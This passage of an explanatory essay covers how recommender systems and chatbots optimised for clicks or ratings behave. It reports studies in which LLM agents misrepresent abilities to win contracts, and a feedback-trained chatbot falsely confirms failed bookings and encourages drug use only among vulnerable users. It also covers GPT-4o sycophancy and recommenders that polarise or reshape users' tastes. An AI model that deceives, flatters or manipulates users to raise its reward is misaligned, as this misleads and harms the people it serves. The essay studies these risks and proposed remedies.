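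Later simulations have also found deception in markets where it is profitable. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents developed ways to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that training such agents to maximise financial gain is risky.

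### Misleading only the users who reward it

A low average rate of deception can hide a system that deceives only certain people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) showed how this could happen, almost a year before El and Zou's paper. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation and retraining.

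In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about a problem such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training.

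The researchers then changed the drug-use task so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background information, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximises the reward because 98% of users rate good advice highest and the rest rate encouragement highest. The result held even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

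Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

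All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. Two companies have since described milder problems with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it released the update because A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

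*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained partly on the heart reactions users can add to its replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The version with the strongest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. With too much of this training, the model also learned to end replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Neither company reported that its model had singled out vulnerable users, so the evidence of such targeting comes from simulations.

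### Who bears the harm

Deception harms the people who believe it and the honest competitors who lose customers to it. El and Zou point out that companies using these models may be held accountable for the harm only if they are found legally liable.

In the second dark-pattern experiment, the people with the least education were the most affected:

| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns | Increase |
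|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

A company that looked only at acceptance rates under dark patterns would not discover that the patterns had more than doubled the rate in the least educated group, because that group's rate was still the lowest. The increase is visible only in a comparison with the control group.

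On their trading platform, Zac and colleagues found that people in every group were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. They argue for protecting all consumers, not just groups traditionally seen as vulnerable. They also cite an American survey in which decision-making biases varied more among highly educated people than between the most and least educated. This may explain part of the disagreement, since schooling would then poorly predict how easily pressure sways a person. A learning system doesn't need such predictors if it can observe how each person responds.

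### Ad review, reputation and repeat custom

Platforms can reply that they review ads, that deceiving people would damage their reputation, and that sellers need customers to come back.

Review works best when there is something to check a claim against, as in ByteDance's screening of AI-written titles for invented facts. A reviewer who sees just the words "Only two left" can't know how many rooms are empty. Coverage also varies by subject. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe but had no comparable rule against training models for sales or social media engagement. It's hard to say how much deception ad review misses, because a platform can't count the deceptive ads it fails to recognise.

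Repeat business discourages deception only if customers discover it and the seller counts their later orders. Suppose an honest ad brings in 100 customers, a misleading one brings in 120, and every order earns $10. If 40% of the honest ad's customers order once more, that ad earns $1,400. If only 10% of the misled customers do, the misleading ad earns $1,320, although a test that counted only first orders would put it 20% ahead. If the misled customers never find out and 40% order again, the misleading ad earns $1,680.

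The dark-pattern experiments suggest that customers often won't punish companies for milder pressure. In the second experiment, hiding the price in small grey print and claiming that only three memberships were left improved participants' mood. But they never saw a bill, and might have felt differently a month later. Zac and colleagues cite an estimate that about 97% of the most popular websites and apps in Europe use practices that users perceive as dark patterns, so fear of losing customers has not eliminated them.

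*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested reputation in a simulated online market with AI sellers. With reputation alone, dishonest sales still produced 3% to 4% of profits. Adding warranties nearly ended deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or debt, but in a price war deception was at about the same level as with reputation alone. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that research on dishonest AI sellers has mostly diagnosed the problem or tried to change the model, and has neglected the incentives a marketplace operator can set.

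## When the system changes the users it learns from

What a system shows people can change what they click, and their clicks become training data that changes what the system shows next. Most of the examples so far leave out this feedback loop. They assume that people's tastes stay the same while a system learns them, so that a comedy fan who has seen the romance poster a hundred times is still a comedy fan. With the loop, the click rate may rise because the system has learned its users' tastes or because what it shows has changed those tastes.

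Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran a laboratory experiment with a custom-built music player and concluded that people commonly adapt their behaviour to influence later recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said they did so in daily life. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want the service to recommend too much of it, so a system that counts a skip as dislike would get their preferences wrong.

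### Why the time horizon matters

A contextual bandit chooses the variant with the highest expected reward on this visit:

bandit's objective = E[r₀]

Reinforcement learning can instead plan over a series of visits and maximise the discounted sum of rewards:

planner's objective = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward on the next visit, and E the average over chance. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts. What the system shows now can change the user's taste, and the user's taste affects every later reward. The bandit gains nothing by making a user easier to please later, because later rewards aren't in its objective. (Neither are they in AdLlama's, whose reinforcement learning scored one text at a time.)

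Suppose a news app can put a plain or an alarming headline on its stories, and a reader visits twice. At first the reader clicks plain headlines 10% of the time and alarming ones 6%. Seeing one alarming headline gives the reader a taste for them, and from then on they click alarming headlines 20% of the time. With γ = 0.9:

| Headlines shown | First visit | Second visit | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
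| Plain, then plain | 10% | 10% | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 |
| Alarming, then alarming | 6% | 20% | 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24 |

The bandit starts with the plain headline, while the planner starts with the alarming one, even though nobody has to program it to persuade anyone. The planner gets four percentage points fewer clicks today but more than recovers them tomorrow, and it would make the same choice for any γ above 0.4. With more visits ahead, the alarming headline can be worth showing even if it is unlikely to change the reader's taste. If the reader will return ten times and later clicks count in full, any chance above 4% is enough.

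A bandit can still change its readers' tastes by accident. Suppose it explores by showing an alarming headline on 5% of visits, and each showing has a 50% chance of permanently changing the reader's taste. After 30 visits each, about 53% of readers will have changed, and the bandit will then show them the alarming headlines they now click.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of the planner's result. In their model, a user has one of two sets of preferences, and a certain action permanently moves the user from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, it will cause the change as long as it looks far enough ahead, because the gains over enough later steps will make up for any temporary loss.

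In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 and turns him into a believer, after which each one gives +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him.

A short planning horizon can keep a system from changing users for later gain, but it can also make the system ignore delayed costs. Clickbait, for example, wins a click now but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

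### What simulated recommenders learned

A system trained only for immediate results can also learn behavior with long-term effects because of how its engineers select it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A recommender can raise its accuracy score by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable, and the score can't be used to tell which happened.

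They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next. The researchers wanted a learner that counts only the current reward and therefore defects, and ordinary learners did defect. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often ended up cooperating, because those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when they were compared and so were copied. A company that compares versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the most successful one does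 something similar, even if every version is a bandit.

Setting γ to zero was not a reliable safeguard either. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from its choice in the previous round.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and used the service less if the top article didn't interest them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. To counter this, the researchers rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier.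 This largely worked in the game but not in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a planner that recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They designed the five simulated users to become keener on their own side's articles after seeing the opposing side's, as some research has found real users do. One of the five, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or a right-wing one.

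With a left-wing user, the trained system used the first quarter of the session mainly to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked them. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, the kind of articles they already liked. It followed the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

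Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. They also tested a simple rule that recommends at random for ten rounds and then sticks with the source that has done best. It got about as many clicks as the polarising strategy. They find this worrying because the training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a milder one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a company would lose few clicks by forbidding the polarising strategy.

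Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could detect shifts in users' preferences before launching a recommender and train it to avoid causing them. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and these tastes drifted towards ones that the feed made convenient. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

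The researchers gave each recommender three scores, based on the user's taste at the time, the taste they started with, and the taste they would have developed with random recommendations. The third stands in for how the user's taste would have changed without the system. The penalised versions were optimised for all three scores, weighted equally.

| | Taste at the time | Starting taste | Taste under random recommendations | Sum |
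|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the highest engagement (first column), but users with their original tastes would have got nothing out of its recommendations. The penalised version has the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained on that sum. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company might consider it a large one.

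A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. They then used the network to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had launched. A penalised recommender trained entirely on these predictions scored 15.52 in total, almost as much as one trained on the simulated users. The network ranked the systems correctly, but it rated the unpenalised planner at 8.91 instead of its true 6.33, which made that dangerous system look safer than it was.

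All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers gave the system a way to change people. The results show that ordinary training methods can find such a way if one exists. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on the incentive, and that real users may behave differently.

### Tests on real users

The evidence on whether recommendations change real people's attitudes is mixed. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube's interface, some with more partisan recommendations. They found no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, but the concern is about years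 of use. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), Liu, Baum and colleagues caution that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a longer experiment in which changing people's exposure to posts hostile to the other party did alter how they felt about that party. The study lasted ten days and used participants' own feeds. Follow-up surveys were completed by 1,256 people, 727 in a test of less exposure and 529 in a test of more. Few participants understood how their feeds had been changed, so they probably weren't just giving the expected answers.

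On YouTube, the effect of past viewing on recommendations seems to fade fairly quickly. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi (2024) reports that when partisan viewers switch to moderate videos, the sidebar stops reflecting their old preference within roughly 30 videos, though the homepage takes longer. Hosseinmardi concludes that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, make it more moderate.

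None of these studies let a system learn how to change its users. Dezfouli and colleagues' system did learn to steer people's choices in the game with the two squares, but it didn't try to alter anyone's lasting tastes.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the best evidence of the loop at full scale. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, wanted people to spend less time on it at night. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers to go to sleep.

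From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others, whose feeds could still include the clips without a bonus. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

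| Change relative to the control group | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.18% | +14.75% |
| First week afterwards | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| Sixth week | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| Eighth week | No clear difference | +3.6% |

Most users in these averages never saw a reminder. If the whole effect came from those who saw one because of the bonus, their night use rose by about 93% in the campaign week. It is hard to believe that one clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day had such a large effect unless something else in the feed changed too.

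Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender changed it. Before the campaign, the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had no data to correct this mistake. The comedy poster with no clicks in ten showings had the same problem. The campaign forced the system to explore, and after the bonus ended, it kept what it had learned.

Their model makes the argument precise. Let θ be the share of celebrity-related videos that would suit a user best and λ the share in the feed:

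quality of the match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

new estimate of θ = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × θ

The weight ω is larger when the new data are more informative. Since changing the feed has costs, the platform updates it only if the new estimate differs enough from the old one. Suppose θ is 0.9, the old estimate is 0.5, and the platform ignores differences of up to 0.2. Routine data with a weight of 0.2 move the estimate to 0.58, so the platform leaves the feed unchanged. Campaign data with a weight of 0.75 move it to 0.8, so the platform updates the feed, and match quality rises from 0.84 to 0.99.

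Several findings support this account. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign used it no more than similar people in the control group. The campaign also didn't increase viewing of live streams, which a different system selects, so it probably had not just made people fonder of the app. In the eight weeks afterwards, the mix of recommended videos was still different. Games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, and anime and sports also rose, while books, cars and current affairs fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most.

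Luo and colleagues also considered whether the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities. If so, people should have become especially likely to watch the celebrity-related videos the feed offered. Instead, they watched a larger share of the offered videos in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to celebrities. The researchers think the system had also got better at picking videos within each category.

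The rise in use is much more certain than the reason for it. The model predicts the largest changes for users whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. After the campaign, celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in relative terms, much less than games. The published tests also don't rule out the possibility that the campaign got people into the habit of watching at night. Because the recommender takes the time of day into account, this habit would shift their feeds towards whatever night-time viewers watch. The rise in use may also be underestimated, because both groups share one recommender and the control group's feeds may have changed too.

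If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign mainly corrected the system's estimate of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves, which would make it evidence of a feedback loop rather than of user tampering. A better-matched feed late at night could help or harm users, and the study didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so it is unknown whether they were better off. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use fell by about 2%, as the platform had intended, though the drop may have been due to chance.

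### Which changes count as harm

A listener on a music service could have the same numbers as the news reader in the earlier example. At first this listener plays familiar songs 10% of the time and jazz 6%, but hearing some jazz gives them a taste for it, and from then on they play it 20% of the time. Most people would call this a good recommendation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob in their 2024 paper, noting that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Because the rewards are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only the rewards can distinguish the listener from the news reader.

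They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count when a person changes, and find fault with all of them. Five show the range:

| Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's view at each moment | Rewards changing people into users who are easier to please |
| The user's view at the end | Ignores every objection they had before the change |
| The user's view at the start | Can lock in early tastes |
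| The views they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those views |
| Every view the user could come to hold | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks applies the first standard, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. Relying on the starting view can justify drastic influence, even though it sounds safer. Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

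The last standard is their own proposal. It accepts a system only if

expected reward with the system ≥ expected reward without it

according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A good tutor might pass, if the pupil would approve both before and after the lessons. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, because the believer and the sceptic disagree about everything else.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead of judging its direction. The limits would cap both how far and how fast a system could shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. This would catch a video feed that quickly wears down someone's patience for anything long. It would also restrict a music teacher who transforms a pupil's taste in a month, and it would miss a harmful drift slow enough to stay under the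 limit. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right one depends on culture and on a person's stage of life.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. Only an incentive to preserve preferences would discourage the system from showing someone a good argument that might change their mind. A company that removed the incentive to change preferences would not have to decide which changes are good. But it would need a reliable way to remove that incentive, and rotating the learners did not work in the simulated news service.

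## Changing what the system is rewarded for

A company can keep the same learning method and change the number it maximises. In the film example, the misleading thriller poster got 130 plays, of which viewers abandoned 104, while the honest posters got 115, of which they abandoned 23. Suppose the service subtracts a penalty, a, for each abandoned play:

reward = plays − a × abandoned plays

When a is 0.2, the honest posters score 110.4 and the misleading one scores 109.2, so a penalty worth a fifth of a play is enough to change which scores higher.

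### Counting what happens after the click

Netflix's rewards take into account what happens after a member presses play. In his 2018 talk, Basilico counted an image as successful if the member watched and enjoyed the title, and as unsuccessful if the member didn't play it, gave up on it or didn't enjoy it. For written synopses, Netflix pairs the take fraction with an abandonment rate, which is how often people stop soon after starting, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). In a post from August 2024, republished by Frontend Feeds (2024), Netflix engineers call the repeated refinement of such measures "reward engineering". They accept that click-through rate may be a reasonable reward for ads, where the click is the target action, but warn that relying on it too heavily elsewhere can promote clickbait.

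YouTube has a similar rule for creators, who can test up to three titles or thumbnails on a video. As YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains, the platform shows the versions over the same period, for up to two weeks, and then gives everyone the one with the most watch time. YouTube's stated reason is that a good title or thumbnail keeps people from wasting time on the wrong videos. The test compares watch time per impression, according to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails*, which is the product of two quantities:

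watch time per showing = click-through rate × average watch time per click

YouTube's creator liaison gave this combination as the reason for the choice (Rene, 2024, in *Rene's Top Five on YouTube*). Suppose a plain thumbnail gets a CTR of 5% and holds viewers for six minutes, while a lurid one gets 8% and holds them for three. The plain one wins, with 0.30 minutes of watch time per impression to the lurid one's 0.24. If the lurid one's CTR were 12%, it would win with 0.36 minutes, even though its viewers still watch for only half as long. Rewarding watch time therefore discourages clickbait only if viewers leave quickly enough to cancel out the extra clicks.

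Watch time is a fairer measure here than for choosing between videos, because all the versions are for the same video and none gains from being longer. But an hour someone enjoyed still counts the same as an hour they regret, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, watch time rises as content becomes harder to stop watching.

### Asking people

Surveys can ask about satisfaction or regret directly, but the results are misleading when some kinds of viewer answer more often than others. Suppose 500 fans and 500 casual viewers watch a video after seeing a new thumbnail, and 90% of the fans and 40% of the casual viewers are satisfied. If 4% of the fans and 1% of the casual viewers answer the survey, the service gets 25 answers, 20 of them positive. It concludes that 80% of viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 65%.

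The service can correct this with inverse propensity scoring, using each group's response rate as the propensity:

(18/0.04 + 2/0.01) / 1,000 = (450 + 200) / 1,000 = 65%

But if one of the five casual viewers changes their mind, the estimate moves by ten percentage points. The method also assumes that the casual viewers who answer are like those who don't.

Companies can also train a model on the survey answers they have, use it to predict how everyone else would have answered, and include those predictions in the reward. This gives the system a signal every time it shows an item, but it also makes the kind of reward hacking that Meta saw with AdLlama more likely, so companies have to keep surveying people about what the system currently shows them.

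The wording of the question also matters. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta developed a survey measure called Retentive Relevance, which asks whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. They report that it is a stronger predictor than questions about immediate satisfaction. That is useful to Meta, but someone who wishes they could stay away from an app might truthfully answer that they will return.

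### Waiting for the long run

Retention, meaning whether people still use a service weeks or months later, is harder to inflate with a misleading picture, but it is slow to measure and changes very little. If 2% of subscribers cancel each month and a better way of choosing pictures lowers that to 1.98%, a company would need about 7.7 million subscribers in each test group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a month.

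*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates its estimate of a show's lasting appeal as partial results arrive, because waiting several weeks for the full reward slows learning. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports a live test on a shelf of recommended shows. The number of days people were active with a show over the next 60 days rose by 7% per impression, and minutes and return days rose by over 10%. People discovered slightly fewer shows per impression, so a team that counted only first plays would have rejected the system.

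Google's researchers looked for short-term behaviour that could stand in for the long-term outcome. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* describes a search through the logs of a platform with billions of users for patterns that predicted more frequent visits five months later. The researchers compared people who had started with the same visiting frequency, which removes one obvious source of error, but other differences between those people can still mislead. For example, if people who save videos tend to come back because they are already keen, getting everyone to save more videos won't necessarily bring them back.

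A company can check such stand-ins with a holdback, a group of users who keep the old system while everyone else gets the new one. Netflix runs these tests periodically on a small fraction of its members, because changes that each looked good in a short test may add up to less than expected. It trains its recommender on signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which it treats as proxies for retention. In the 60-day holdback that Aridor and colleagues studied, the number of days on which people played something rose by 0.21%, and the gains in engagement held steady or grew over the period. The drawback is that the holdback group goes without the improvements.

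Even perfect data on retention would not fully show how much people value a service, because they may keep it out of habit or because they lack a good alternative.

### Several goals in one formula

Since each measure misses something, companies usually combine them. A hotel site could score each way of presenting a room like this:

score = value of bookings + w × total satisfaction − c × pressure

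Suppose 1,000 people see each of three presentations and every booking earns the site $10. Guests rate their satisfaction from −1 to 1. Pressure is 1 if the page has a countdown clock and 0 otherwise.

| | Plain description | Vivid description | Countdown clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score with w = 0, c = 0 | 500 | 560 | **650** |
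| Score with w = 5, c = 0 | 700 | **728** | 715 |
| Score with w = 12, c = 0 | **980** | 963 | 806 |
| Score with w = 0, c = 100 | 500 | **560** | 550 |

Each presentation wins under some choice of weights. Setting w to 5 treats a fully satisfied guest as worth $5 on top of the commission, and booking data cannot show whether $5 is the right value. Small errors can also change the result. With w at 5, overestimating satisfaction with the countdown by 0.05 would raise the countdown's score to 731 and make it the winner.

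### Rules that extra sales can't override

If the reward is a weighted sum of bookings and penalties for faults, enough bookings can outweigh any penalty. The system would then choose a false claim about a sea view if the claim sold enough rooms. A fixed rule against false claims is safer than a penalty.

Netflix applies such a rule to the short explanations in its app, which might describe a film as a heartfelt holiday romance much like one the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model writes each explanation and another, the judge, checks it against three essential criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential. If it fails, the writing model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails. More than 75% pass, and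 the process costs a few thousand dollars a week for hundreds of thousands of explanations.

The judge needs checking as well. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and Netflix compares both the judge and the individual raters with the majority verdict. An alert goes off if

judge's score < raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The judge stayed above this limit throughout a five-week live test on tens of millions of members. Showing checked explanations, rather than none, led to 0.3% more sessions in which people found something to play, and shifted viewing slightly towards titles they hadn't seen. Because no group saw unchecked explanations, the test can't show how much the checks contributed.

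Each retry gives a bad text another chance to pass the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts and the writing model has no accurate information about a title, so that every draft is bad. With four attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The weekly reviews at Netflix also found explanations that met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Kong and colleagues suggest eventually training the writing model on the judge's verdicts, keeping the essential criteria as fixed constraints and optimising only the softer ones, such as style.

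A company can also restrict the options the system can choose from. At Netflix, people pick the images that the algorithm can use, and Basilico and his colleagues wanted every image to represent its title so that the system could not learn to serve clickbait. Picking images by hand takes staff time and rules out some variants that might have done well. Pinterest's penalty for tall pictures is a softer restriction, because the system can still choose a tall picture.

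The number of notifications needs a limit. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?* that a system rewarded for immediate responses will always send one, because the harm comes later, when an annoyed user turns notifications off. Suppose a notification brings 0.05 extra visits today but adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the user disables notifications, which would mean 100 fewer future visits. The expected loss is 0.1 visits, twice the gain. Companies usually rely on rules of thumb, such as a daily cap, but these need retuning whenever the system changes. At Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues instead modelled how each notification would affect the user's behaviour over several days. A cap is less precise than such a model but still works when the model is wrong.

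### Nudging people towards other goals

The same methods can promote something other than sales. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested this with 529 people. About half chose an instant coffee, and the rest chose a hotel in Vienna. Participants listed their preferences and then saw four options that matched those preferences about equally well. Two had a verified green attribute, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option, and the researchers varied what it wrote about the green ones.

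| Explanation of the green options | Chose a green option |
|---|---|
| No mention of sustainability | 51% |
| Names the green attribute | 54% |
| Describes the good it does | 69% |
| Describes other customers choosing it | 67% |

Only naming the attribute, beside a green badge, made no significant difference. Describing its benefits beside the same badge changed the choices of about 15 more people in every hundred. These participants also found the choice easier, and their satisfaction with it did not change. The effects were similar for coffee and hotels.

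These are large effects for a single sentence, but the conditions favoured them. Nobody paid for anything, the options had no prices, brands or ratings, and the researchers had removed most other reasons to prefer one option. Participants also saw the explanations only once.

The sentences about other customers have a more serious problem, because the prompt gave the model the product's attributes and the participant's preferences but no data on what anyone had bought. One sentence said that customers browsing similar coffees had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging". Halimeh and colleagues audited the texts and found that the green attribute supported the sustainability claim in 99.2% of them, but that check would not catch invented claims about other customers. A shop that used such a sentence without sales data to support it would be deceiving its customers, even if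 for a good cause. An accuracy check therefore has to cover every claim in a text, not only the one the designers care about.

Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis (*Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, 2023) tried to get people to read more varied news. In an online survey, 117 people chose one of four articles on each of three topics: climate, migration and veganism. One article in each set differed from the others in features such as tone or political perspective. The control group saw this article without a label. A second group saw it with a message about their past reading habits, and a third saw it with an appeal to social norms and a picture of joined hands.

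People chose the unusual article 8.8% of the time without a label, 14.6% with the message about their habits, and 23.7% with the social appeal. Only the last increase was statistically significant. Picking at random would have given 25%, so the social appeal seems to have overcome most of the reluctance to choose that article without making it a favourite. The evidence is weak because only 31 people saw the social appeal, and the analysis treated each person's three choices as if they came from different people. The message about reading habits was also hypothetical, because the researchers had no record of what anyone had read.

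Neither system learned from people's choices. A bandit algorithm could easily choose between the two successful explanations for coffee, but rewarding it for the share of green purchases would encourage exaggeration just as rewarding it for sales would.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Greener packaging mainly benefits other people, and a reader may have good reasons for skipping an article that an editor considers balancing. Someone has to decide that these goals justify steering people. Thaler and Sunstein argued that a nudge should help people choose better by their own standards. To apply this test to the coffee experiment, one could check whether the explanations mostly influenced participants who already cared about the environment. If they worked equally well on people who didn't, the designers would be substituting their own values for the users'. Companies that optimise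 for sales also make a value judgement, because setting w to zero gives satisfaction no weight.

User controls let the people affected make part of the decision. A booking site could offer a switch that hides countdown clocks, and a video service could let people choose how much weight to give their own ratings. These settings have an advantage over clicks because people choose them before seeing a tempting thumbnail, so they should reflect enrichment more than temptation, in Anwar and colleagues' terms.

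The people in Cen's study who adapted their behaviour to steer recommendations evidently wanted this kind of influence, but people who want control won't necessarily look for a settings page. Hearts for Meta's chatbot were rare, which suggests that people seldom give feedback even when it takes a single tap. If 5% of a booking site's customers ever used the switch for countdown clocks, the other 95% would get the company's default setting.

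## Legal limits on optimised presentation

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans false claims that an offer is about to end, made to rush people into a decision. A hotel site that uses a fake countdown clock is therefore breaking the law, whatever settings it offers its customers. A false "Only two left" is a misleading statement about availability under the same directive. A court can order the trader to stop without proof that anyone lost money, or that the trader was negligent or meant to mislead, so it makes no difference whether a copywriter or a bandit algorithm chose the words.

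True statements that pressure the customer are harder to regulate, as are presentations that work for reasons nobody has identified. Several newer laws are meant to cover them.

### What the AI Act forbids

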